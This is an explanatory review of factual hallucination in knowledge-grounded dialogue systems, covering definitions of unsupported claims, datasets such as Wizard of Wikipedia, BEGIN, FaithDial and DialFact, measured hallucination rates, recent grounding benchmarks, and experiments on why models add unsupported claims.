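# Factual hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue systems and how DialFact and related datasets measure it

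## What a knowledge-grounded dialogue system is and what counts as an unsupported claim

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system is a computer program that converses with a person and takes the facts for its replies from a written source, often a Wikipedia passage. The system either receives the passage or searches for one itself. Anyone who doubts a reply can check it against the source. When a reply makes a factual claim that the source does not support, researchers call the claim a hallucination, even if it is true.

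*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) defines the task formally. At turn *n*, the system has a dialogue history, H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), where each u is one speaker's turn, and pieces of knowledge, K = (k₁, …, kⱼ). It must produce a reply that fits the history and is supported by a non-empty subset M of K. The system can leave most of K unused, but it must use at least one piece, and the pieces it uses must together support the whole reply.

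### The wizard and the apprentice

Much of the research on such systems builds on *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), a collection of conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers chat about a topic such as Gouda cheese, bowling or Arnold Schwarzenegger. One of the pair, the apprentice, plays a curious learner and sees only the chat, while the other, the wizard, also sees text from Wikipedia. Whenever the apprentice sends a message, a program searches Wikipedia for the topic and the last two turns and shows the wizard about 61 sentences. The wizard clicks the sentence most relevant to the reply they have in mind, or "no sentence used" (6.2% of the time), and then writes the reply. Wizards have instructions to work the sentence into the conversation in a fun and engaging way rather than parrot it.

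This produced 22,311 conversations with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, or about nine turns per conversation. Dinan and colleagues collected them to train a model to play the wizard. In one of their designs, the model first picks a sentence and then writes a reply, word by word, from that sentence and the conversation so far. The best selection model of 2018 chose the same sentence as the human wizard only about a quarter of the time, though several of the roughly sixty candidates may have worked equally well. A model that picks an irrelevant sentence but reports it accurately has not hallucinated, because hallucination concerns the step from the source to the reply.

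*How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reprints a typical exchange. An apprentice loves chocolate, names Hershey as a favorite and asks for the wizard's. The wizard selects a Wikipedia sentence that says the company's headquarters are in Hershey, Pennsylvania, which is also home to Hershey's Chocolate World. The wizard agrees about Hershey and adds, "Do you know that Hershey's HQ is actually located in Hershey, Pennsylvania?" The source supports the claim about the location, but it cannot support the wizard's fondness for the chocolate, and nobody would expect a source for a personal taste.

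The dataset pairs each wizard reply with the sentence the wizard clicked as its source, but the wizard may also have added claims from memory. Kim and colleagues still treat every wizard reply as supported because of this pairing.

### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

Suppose a model takes the wizard's role and has the same Wikipedia sentence about Hershey's headquarters. A reply that the company is headquartered in Chicago would contradict the sentence. A reply that Milton Hershey founded the company in 1894 would go beyond it, because the sentence contains nothing about who founded the company or when. (Both replies are invented.)

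The usual names for these faults come from research on automatic summarization. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, called a hallucination intrinsic when a summary misrepresents material from the document, and extrinsic when it adds material that is not in the document. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, defined intrinsic hallucination more precisely, as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination as output that the source can neither confirm nor contradict. They also applied both terms to dialogue, where the source is the conversation so far, the supplied knowledge, or both. So the Chicago reply is an intrinsic hallucination and the founding reply is an extrinsic one. A reply that contradicts the system's own earlier turn is also intrinsic.

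The same definitions apply when the source is not prose. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that draw on a knowledge graph, which stores facts in the form subject, relation, object. It classes a reply that makes Jay Roach the director of *Titanic* as extrinsic because no entry in the relevant part of the graph corresponds to it, though an extrinsic claim can still be harmful.

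The line is also not always easy to draw. Ji and colleagues' example of an intrinsic hallucination in chat is a reply praising "Roger Nadal", when the source lists Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal. This reply garbles the source more than it contradicts it. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* merged contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies into one category, because a pilot in which annotators had to separate them showed that the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate.

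Researchers have since also come to define these terms differently. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) focuses on large language models that answer from memory, often with no source text, so it redefines extrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data. It defines intrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the input, including content that the input merely fails to support. Under these definitions, the founding reply changes from extrinsic to intrinsic, because the headquarters sentence does not support it and a large model's training data very probably do contain it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the older definitions, in which extrinsic means "not in the source", and most work on dialogue with a supplied text has used them too. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)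 points out that a comparison across benchmarks is partly a comparison of definitions, so anyone comparing error rates needs to know which definitions were used.

### Faithful is not the same as true

The reply correctly states that Milton Hershey founded the company in 1894, but it is still a hallucination because the sentence about the headquarters contains no information about when the company was founded. Changing the date to 1914 would make the reply false, but its label would stay the same for the same reason.

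Researchers call a reply faithful when the source supports all of its factual content. Ji and colleagues use "factuality" only for whether a reply is true in the world. Bang and colleagues give an example where the two differ. A user pastes in a document that puts the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is true but unfaithful, because the document supports only "Mars," which is false.

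The opening example in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* has a source passage about the five boroughs of New York City and their consolidation in 1898. A user who has never been there asks to hear more, and a model based on GPT-2 replies that New York State has "over 46,000 large metropolitan areas" and is the most populous state in the country. Both statements are false, but the annotators considered only whether the passage supported them, and it supports neither.

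Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned the idea into a test for annotators. Given a source P and a statement s, the annotator judges whether a reader would affirm "According to P, s". The paper leaves whether P is trustworthy to a separate evaluation.

One reason to check replies for support rather than truth is that support is easier to judge. Annotators can usually decide whether a passage supports a reply, but judging truth requires an outside authority, which Bang and colleagues note can be difficult to define and even controversial. There is also evidence that unsupported additions deserve suspicion. In the one-sentence news summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (additions not in the source) were wrong. Those summaries came from models of 2020 and earlier, so the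 figure is a poor guide to current ones.

Maynez and colleagues held that additions to a summary are acceptable if they are true and improve it. One of their models correctly supplied the year 2016 for a London mayoral election that the article had left undated, but in the same sentence it made up a Conservative MP named Zac Goldwin. The case for allowing additions is stronger in chat, where, as Ji and colleagues observe, people want a partner who is engaging as well as faithful. A reply can score well on faithfulness and still be dull, which fits the ratings that Dinan and colleagues collected. On topics seen in training, the words of their sentence-picking model overlapped more with the topic's Wikipedia page than those of human partners did (30.0 against 11.1 on a scale to 100), but people rated the model 2.92 out of 5 and the humans 4.13.

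### How fact verification works

Researchers studied fact verification, the task of deciding whether a text supports a statement, before they applied it to dialogue. Many fact verification systems follow the design of FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the opening sections of popular Wikipedia pages, then altered the claims by negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them broader or narrower. In a separate step, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled the claim Supported if the evidence confirmed it, Refuted if the evidence contradicted it, or Not Enough Information if the evidence was not enough to decide.

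An automatic checker does the same task in three steps. An example of a claim it might check is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA.

1. The checker retrieves documents, in this case the Wikipedia pages on the 1992 Los Angeles riots and on Los Angeles County.
2. It selects sentences from them: one places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another describes that county as the most populous in the country.
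3. It judges the claim against the selected sentences. Neither would do alone, but together they yield Supported.

An error at any step spoils the result. The first FEVER system, in 2018, gave the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, but gave both the right verdict and the right evidence for only 31.87%.

The third step is an entailment task, which has also been studied separately from fact verification. One text entails another if the second follows from the first, and an entailment model classifies a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) supplied sentence pairs with these labels. The labels correspond to Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information, and FEVER's first system used an entailment model for its last step. Verification also requires searching for the evidence, which an entailment model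 is given as input.

People do not always agree on such labels. In the 2015 corpus, five annotators used all three labels for one description, of a happy woman in a fairy costume with an umbrella. Thorne and colleagues had similar trouble separating Refuted from Not Enough Information. They advised annotators that "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. Yet FEVER labels the claim that the iPhone 4 is a dial telephone as Refuted, based on a sentence that only calls it a smartphone. The label relies on the shared assumption that a smartphone cannot be a dial telephone, which the evidence does not state. The invented Chicago reply falls between the two cases, since companies do occasionally have two headquarters.

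Two of FEVER's verdicts also seem to match the two kinds of hallucination, Refuted for intrinsic and Not Enough Information for extrinsic, but they match only when the evidence is the same. The claim that Milton Hershey founded the company in 1894 is an extrinsic hallucination when checked against the one sentence in front of the wizard, but a FEVER annotator, who could search all of Wikipedia, would very likely label it Supported.

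### Why conversation is harder to check

A FEVER claim averages 9.4 words or punctuation marks and is meant to stand on its own. Kim and colleagues give the example of a claim that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003. In a chat, the same fact might appear between praise for the song and a "you know?", so the checker has to separate what it can check from what it cannot. Some replies, such as "I don't know about that", have nothing to check and therefore contain no unsupported claim. A system could avoid hallucination entirely by giving only replies like this, but it would never provide any information.

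Opinions and factual claims can be hard to tell apart. In *DialFact*, a test set of conversational claims, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) mention the claim that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time, which some readers take as a personal opinion and others as something to verify. Statements about oneself raise another difficulty when the speaker is a machine. One of Dinan and colleagues' models, which chose its replies from a set written by people, told its human partner that it had a Kindle but did not use it for books, a claim no encyclopedia could confirm or refute.

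Pronouns and omitted words can also make a reply hard to check. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, from November 1968, and then asks how old Harrison was at the time. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". By itself, this is neither true nor false. Adding Harrison's name isn't enough, because he was 25 for only one year. An annotator has to work out the full statement, that George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and apply the "According to P" test to that. Here P gives his date of birth and the album's release date, so the annotator must also subtract one from the other. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators first decide, with the source hidden, whether they could understand the reply, because readers who have seen the source tend to fill the gaps in a vague reply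 without noticing.

People also convey factual claims through questions. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a speaker who has never been to Ireland asks, "Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?", which implies a false claim without stating it. Rashkin and colleagues' definition covers only declarative sentences, and they left questions and their presuppositions to future work. Read strictly, the definition also excludes the human wizard's remark about Hershey, because its only checkable fact follows "Do you know that".

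## How often dialogue replies go beyond their source

The wizards in *Wizard of Wikipedia* had a Wikipedia sentence to draw on but were free to add other material. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) measured how often the wizards did so, because a model trained on these replies may learn to do the same. They checked a sample of the human replies against the sources, then checked replies from models trained on the human ones.

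### What the human replies contained

The audit also covered two other English datasets. In CMU-DoG, crowdworkers discuss a film using a section of its Wikipedia article. In TopicalChat, they discuss many subjects using facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Two students with a background in linguistics judged 200 randomly chosen replies from each dataset.

They gave each reply one of five labels. A reply was an entailment if the source supported everything in it, a hallucination if it could not be confirmed from the source, and a partial hallucination if it mixed the two. Replies that conveyed no facts, such as "Sounds good", were generic. An uncooperative reply was supported by the source but did not suit the conversation. In one example, an apprentice who cannot find a job and is thinking of retraining as a counselor asks what the wizard does, and the wizard responds with a definition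 of marketing.

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 19.7% of the replies were hallucinations and another 42.3% were partial hallucinations, for a total of 62.0%. The source fully supported about a third of the replies, including the 8.5% that were uncooperative. The totals were similar for CMU-DoG (66.5%) and TopicalChat (63.9%), but most of the unsupported replies in those datasets contained nothing from the source. The students rarely disagreed, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.83 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

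Dziri and colleagues then had four crowdworkers label 4,000 replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia*, where the sources are shortest (about 27 words, compared with 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat). The workers first had to pass a 14-question test and a trial round. They judged 74.4% of the replies to be wholly or partly hallucinated. On a subset of 500 replies that three workers each labeled, they agreed with a kappa of 0.75. A sample of 200 can easily be off by six or seven points but is seldom off by twelve, so the crowdworkers probably also applied the labels more strictly than the students did.

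The annotators also recorded what each reply was doing in the conversation, such as asking a question, giving advice or stating objective information. Most hallucinations were "disclosure", meaning the speaker's own opinions, feelings and experiences, rather than invented facts. Disclosure made up 50.9% of hallucinations in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. In one example, the source says that time-travel stories tend to involve changing history, and the wizard replies that their favorite version is in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, which "Breaks zero logical rules."

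The audit classed over 60% of the replies as hallucinated, but it found far fewer made-up facts. If hallucination means only an unsupported factual claim, which excludes disclosures such as opinions, the rate falls to roughly 30% in *Wizard of Wikipedia* and CMU-DoG and 25% in TopicalChat. These figures are rough because a reply can combine an opinion with an unsupported fact, and because some of the remaining replies are questions and polite agreement.

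Personal remarks are still worth counting when the replies will be used as training data, because a wizard's account of their own life may well be true but cannot be true when a model gives it. One model in the audit was given a source that defines cinematography and a user's question about its opinion of the subject. It replied that it was in school for cinematography and had been "doing the art of photography for over 15 years now."

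### Whether models repeat the fault or amplify it

That model was GPT-2, a general language model from 2019 that Dziri and colleagues trained further on each dataset. They compared it with two systems built to hold conversations based on a text. DoHA processes the document and the conversation separately when generating a reply. CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens, extra markers in the input that steer it away from subjective replies and towards ones the source supports. The same two students labelled 200 replies from each model on each dataset. The table gives the share of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

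| Who wrote the replies | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that models amplify hallucination, even those designed to reduce it. This is clearly right for GPT-2, whose hallucination rate was at least 15 points higher than the human rate on every dataset. The evidence is weaker for DoHA and CTRL. With samples of 200, a gap of less than about nine points could be chance, so DoHA's rate is clearly higher than the human rate only on TopicalChat. CTRL matched the human rate on two datasets and was far below it on the third.

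GPT-2 also changed the kind of fault. Human wizards mostly mixed supported and unsupported material, and only 19.7% of their replies were entirely unsupported. For GPT-2 the figure was 66.0%. (The paper's text gives the rise in "full hallucination" as 19.2 points, but that is the rise in the overall rate. Full hallucination rose by 46.3 points.)

CTRL had a low hallucination rate on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, but 42.0% of its replies there were uncooperative. Most of these copied much or all of the source without adapting it to the conversation. When the user asked what it thought about cinematography, CTRL began with "You're right", recited the definition almost word for word and ended with "What about you?" The students labelled this reply as entailment.

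The comparison is flawed because the human replies came from each dataset's training set and the model replies from its test set, so people and models were not answering the same turns. Counting hallucinations also cannot show why a model produces them. GPT-2 may have learned to hallucinate from the wizards' replies or from its earlier training on internet text, or the cause may be how it picks each word. Dziri and colleagues list several such possibilities but tested none of them. Training the same model on cleaner replies would test the data's influence directly, and this became possible when the group released FaithDial, a corrected version of *Wizard of Wikipedia*.

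### BEGIN and its change of labels

The audit adapted its labels from BEGIN, a collection of model replies for testing automatic checkers that Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (2021). The first version has 8,113 replies from GPT-2 and T5, two language models further trained on *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The models received only the apprentice's last turn and the sentence the wizard had chosen.

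Its labels include entailment and contradiction, as in an entailment model, but split neutral into hallucination (on topic but impossible to verify from the source), off-topic and generic. Annotators answered a series of questions about each sentence of a reply, mostly on scales from 1 to 5, such as whether the source fully supported it and whether any part contradicted the source. A fixed procedure then turned the answers into one label.

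In the development set, which is a tenth of the data, 33.6% of the replies were entailments, 32.2% hallucinations, 27.5% generic, 6.1% off-topic and 0.6% contradictions. So these models were far more likely to add to the source than to contradict it. In one contradiction, the source described the traditional three-year program at most law schools, but the model replied that most of them "only offer a 10 year program".

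The hallucination figure is too low because each reply could have only one label. According to the annotators' answers, 78% of the generic replies and 71% of the off-topic ones may also have contained hallucinated information. Adding those to the hallucinations and contradictions raises the share of unsupported replies from about a third to nearly 60%.

Agreement was also poor. Two more annotators answered the questions for about 15% of the replies, and Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same end points as kappa, averaged about 0.41. Some disagreements were slight, such as a 4 against a 5. Others carried over from one question to the next. For example, an annotator who thought a reply was not meant to inform was never asked whether the source supported it.

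The revised version of BEGIN, published as *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, has just three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. Dziri and colleagues had three annotators judge each of its 12,288 replies, and alpha rose to about 0.7. About 70% of the replies were not attributable. This figure can't be compared directly with the 32% labelled hallucination in the earlier version, because the replies are different and "not attributable" is a broader category than hallucination was.

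### Attributable to Identified Sources

In Rashkin and colleagues' Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework, annotators first judge whether they can understand a reply with the source hidden. If they can, they apply the "According to P" test. Both steps are yes-or-no questions, and a reply fails if any detail is unsupported. Five annotators from a full-time team of nine judged each reply, and the majority decided.

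For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Rashkin and colleagues took 200 replies from each of four models and 200 from the human wizards. They used only replies to turns that contained a question mark, in order to avoid small talk. Among the replies that annotators could understand, these shares passed:

- human wizards, 15.6%
- Dinan and colleagues' original model, 19.8%
- T5, 39.8%
- Dodeca, a dialogue model trained on many tasks, 60.1%
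- T5 with control tokens, 92.4%

The human score is even lower than in the 2022 audit, where students found about a third of the wizards' replies fully supported. The choice of turns may explain some of the gap, because many questions in a chat are personal. For example, an apprentice from Kentucky asks whether the wizard has ever been there. The wizard replies that their parents are from Kentucky and that they have visited a few times. This reply fails the test because the wizard's source only identifies Kentucky as a state in the east south-central region of the country.

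These results also suggest the opposite of what the audit found about amplification. Every model did at least as well as the people whose replies it had learned from, and three of the four did much better. So models that learn from unfaithful replies do not always amplify the unfaithfulness. Whether they do depends on the model, and probably also on the turns and the scoring.

Rashkin and colleagues asked annotators the same questions about QReCC, a dataset of conversations in which a user asks a series of factual questions. The human answers in QReCC passed 87.8% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the wizards' replies. The difference is due more to the two groups' goals than to how careful they were, since the wizards were meant to be engaging as well as informative. The many unsupported replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* are therefore a problem for anyone who trains a faithful system on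 it, but they don't show that the wizards did their job badly.

The researchers also used QReCC to check that the test measures what it should. T5 passed about 87% of the time when it could read the relevant passage, but less than 26% of the time when it had to answer without it.

One human answer in QReCC was true but failed because of a single date. It says that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*. The passage, about Liverpool football club, mentions the song, its writers and the musical, but not the year. A reply can also pass without answering the question. When a user asked in what era the British Invasion in music happened, T5 replied with a list of bands, which passed because the passage supported it.

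The annotators agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.79 on the second question for *Wizard of Wikipedia* and 0.76 for QReCC. They agreed less with two of the paper's authors, who judged 50 of the QReCC replies independently and then settled on a joint answer (alpha 0.54). The authors tended to be stricter. For example, they rejected a reply, accepted by the annotators, that credits John Mayer with founding a charity when the relevant part of the passage calls him only "mayer". Other researchers have since relabelled samples from BEGIN and the AIS study one claim at a time.

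All of these rates describe models from 2018 to 2021, most of which were trained on the same replies that annotators found unfaithful. Today's models are trained on far more than a few crowdsourced datasets, so there is no reason to expect the old percentages to apply to them.

### Current models with a supplied document

The nearest modern equivalent is FACTS Grounding, a Google DeepMind benchmark introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. In one prompt, the user asks how window-washing robots work and how they will affect the people who do the job now. The benchmark has 1,719 such prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of benchmarks.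 It scores a single reply, unlike HalluHard, another recent test, which follows a conversation over several turns.

Other language models judge whether a reply properly addresses the request and whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A reply must pass both tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash led an early version of the leaderboard, which used three models as judges, with a score of 83.6%.

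In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues published a second version of the benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, with the same prompts but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 36.2%. These scores cannot be compared with the earlier 83.6% because the judges changed.

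Newer models were not always better at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it scored 20 points higher in the same suite's test of answering questions with a search engine. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Staying within a document seems to be a separate skill from knowing or finding facts, and a developer's models can get worse at it while improving in other areas. All of these companies have since released newer models.

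The best model's score of 74.2 means that about a quarter of its replies failed, but some of those were vague or evasive replies that contained no unsupported claim. The benchmark fails such replies because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. The other failed replies contained at least one unsupported claim, which is more likely in a long reply. If a reply made 20 claims and each had a 98% chance of being supported, the whole reply would pass only about two times in three.

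The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 replies, and the counts here are worked out from the precision and recall they report. People found 68 replies unsupported. GPT-5 caught 46 of these but also flagged 69 of the 252 replies that people had passed. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly flagged 42. On average, the two judges would put the unsupported share at about 30%, compared with 21% for people. If they err in the same way on the leaderboard, the scores of the better models are several points too low. The 2021 studies used human judges, so their numbers are more trustworthy in this respect.

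Developers report their own measures in system cards, which document the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a category called input hallucination, which covers inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, the output of tools or the user's earlier turns. This is close to what BEGIN and AIS measured. Two investigator models ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, most with many conversations each, and Anthropic averaged the scores on a scale that goes up to 10. It reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier models. The score combines how often and how badly a model misbehaves in staged scenarios, so it cannot be converted into a share of replies or used to compare Mythos 5.1 with the models on the FACTS leaderboard.

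OpenAI publishes rates of factual error, not of how often replies go beyond their source. Its grader, a language model with web access, checks for factually wrong claims regardless of what text the user supplied. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives two rates each for GPT-5 and older models. For GPT-5's thinking version, 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of replies had at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The rate for o3 is nearly twice as high when measured by reply, even though that measure excludes minor errors.

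OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports error rates in the same two units on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. OpenAI warns that the rates do not reflect how often errors occur in ordinary use. They also do not measure how often the model goes beyond a supplied text. A grader that checks whether claims are true, rather than whether a source supports them, would accept the 1945 date for *Carousel*, which AIS annotators rejected, and could mark down a reply that accurately reported an outdated document.

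## Experiments and theory on why dialogue models add unsupported claims

To test a proposed cause of hallucination, researchers have to change only that factor and count the hallucinations again. They have done this for three causes: missing knowledge, unfaithful replies in the training data, and conflicts between the model's memory and its source. A fourth proposal, that scoring rewards guessing, rests mostly on a mathematical argument.

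### Missing knowledge

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model makes fewer false claims when it has source text than when it can use only what it learned in training. They trained BART-Large, a language model with 400 million parameters, on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and compared a version without search to versions that searched Wikipedia before each reply.

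The search follows a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):

1. Before any conversation starts, a neural network turns each of about 21 million Wikipedia passages into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. At each turn, a second network turns the conversation so far into a vector too.
3. The system scores passages by the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them number by number and add up the results) and keeps the best few, usually five.
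4. It joins each passage to the conversation and gives these pairs to BART, which writes the reply.

The versions differ in how BART combines the passages. RAG-Sequence works out whole replies from one passage at a time. RAG-Token blends the passages at every word:

p(next word) = Σᵢ p(passage i) × p(next word | passage i)

A single sentence can therefore combine a subject from one passage with a date from another. In a third version, FiD-RAG, BART encodes each pair separately but attends to all of them at once as it generates text.

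Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1 because word overlap with the human wizard's reply counts small talk as well as facts. Knowledge F1 instead measures the word overlap between the model's reply and the Wikipedia sentence the wizard used. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the reply's words that appear in the sentence and R is the share of the sentence's words that appear in the reply. A ten-word reply that shares six words with a 20-word sentence has P = 0.6 and R = 0.3, so its Knowledge F1 is 0.4, or 40 on a scale to 100.

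BART scored 17.7 from memory, 26.0 with five retrieved passages and 61.2 when given the source sentence the wizard had used. The human replies scored 35.9, so BART with the right sentence kept closer to its wording than people did. The score is only a rough guide to hallucination, because getting one date wrong hardly lowers it and a true fact from a different sentence adds almost nothing.

Researchers in the lab also rated replies on topics absent from the training data. Some of their results:

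| Model | Passages | Replies with a factual error | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART from memory | none | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

When asked about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval replied that he "was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams." With retrieval, it gave his birth year as 1977 and called him French. Shuster and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, which is fair for some versions but not for RAG-Sequence, which lost 14 points.

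The raters looked for false statements, not unsupported ones, so these percentages are not comparable with those in the 2022 audit. FiD-RAG also called Henry the current manager of Monaco, which was faithful to the copy of Wikipedia it searched but false because that information had gone out of date.

Some errors came from retrieval itself. With 25 passages instead of five, FiD-RAG made factual errors more than twice as often. Its Knowledge F1 on familiar topics fell from 27.7 with five passages to 15.9 with 100, below BART's score without retrieval. When the researchers replaced BART with BlenderBot, a model built for chat, Knowledge F1 also fell as the model got larger, from 23.9 at 90 million parameters to 20.2 at three billion. They suggest that the larger model relied more on its conversational fluency and less on the passages, but they did not test this.

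Shuster and colleagues did test another possible cause from the audit, the way a model chooses its words. Beam search looks for the most probable reply as a whole, while nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates. With the randomness kept low, replies from both methods overlapped with human replies about equally, but the sampled replies had lower Knowledge F1. Shuster and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign of more hallucination, though nobody rated those replies by hand.

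Missing knowledge causes false claims, and supplying text prevents most of them. But missing knowledge cannot be the main reason that systems add unsupported claims when they have the right text. In the audit, GPT-2 had the wizard's sentence at every turn and still hallucinated in most of its replies.

### The replies a model learns from

GPT-2 had learned from replies in which the wizards themselves often added unsupported claims. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters by correcting the wizards' replies and training models on the corrected versions.

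Ten trained crowdworkers first labelled the replies using the audit's categories, then edited them where necessary. They replaced anything the source sentence did not support with something it did, and had to paraphrase the source rather than copy stretches of it. If the sentence could not answer the apprentice's question, the wizard had to admit not knowing and offer something from the sentence instead. Workers also added content to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation.

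In one conversation, an apprentice who is afraid of sharks asks, "Do you surf?" The wizard originally answers that it loves to surf. In the edited version, it says it is a bot and can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks, and describes what a surfer does. The apprentice's next message originally asked where the wizard liked to surf, which no longer made sense, so a worker changed it to a question about waves outside the ocean.

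The workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies and 28.1% of the apprentices' messages across 5,649 conversations. Three new workers then checked 500 edited replies and found 94.4% faithful, compared with 20.9% of the original replies.

Dziri and colleagues trained one copy of T5 on the original conversations and another on the edited ones, then had three people judge 200 replies from each. They repeated this with conversations from other datasets, where the comparison model was trained on each dataset's own replies. Engagement ratings run from 1 to 4.

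| Test conversations | Hallucinated, original training | Hallucinated, FaithDial training | Engagement, original | Engagement, FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 55.8% | 23.2% | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 48.0% | 24.2% | 1.39 | 2.78 |
| CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 48.4% | 1.57 | 2.14 |
| TopicalChat | 71.4% | 41.0% | 2.56 | 2.20 |

The FaithDial model's advantage is good evidence that unfaithful training replies cause unfaithful output. The model had only about a third as much training data, so more data cannot explain the advantage. But training on more faithful replies did not eliminate hallucination. About 6% of the replies in FaithDial are hallucinated, compared with 23% of the replies from the model trained on it.

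Dziri and colleagues also conclude that faithful training makes replies more engaging, except on the two outside datasets. The paper's text reports a drop on one of these, CMU-DoG, but the ratings there rose. These ratings are weak evidence because raters scored engagement only for replies they had already judged faithful, so most of the original T5's chattiest replies, with their invented hobbies and opinions, received no score. Shuster and colleagues rated engagement for every reply and found that it usually fell.

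An automatic classifier gave FaithDial an even better result, with hallucination falling from 46.5% to 4.3%. But the classifier was trained on data in which the hallucinated examples were original replies and many of the faithful ones had been edited, so it may partly have been detecting the editors' style.

A remedy that takes less work is to leave the training replies unchanged and label each one by type. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) does this with the control tokens that the audit later tested in CTRL. During training, a program checks whether each human reply contains "I" or a similar pronoun, how many of its words come from the source sentence, and whether an entailment model classifies it as entailed by that sentence. The program puts a token for each result in front of the input. The model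 therefore learns p(y | x, e, c), the probability of a reply y given the conversation x, the evidence e and the tokens c, whereas an ordinary model learns p(y | x, e). When the system is in use, c is always set to no first person, high overlap and entailment.

Three raters scored 100 replies from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. With the tokens, T5's average score rose from 3.66 to 4.64 for faithfulness and from 2.82 to 4.53 for objectivity, but fell from 4.84 to 4.66 for relevance. Replies generated with the tokens can be less relevant, as when a user said they had no sense of balance and found even a bike hard to ride, and GPT-2 replied that "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials."

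The token against the first person alone raised the share of T5's replies that the entailment model accepted from 44.4% to 65.1%. This fits the audit's finding that most hallucinations were disclosures, since a model that doesn't talk about itself has fewer things to make up. The tokens did not improve reasoning, however. In one example, a user asked whether George Foreman had invented the grill that bears his name, and the source credited the idea to Michael Boehm. GPT-2 with tokens replied, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

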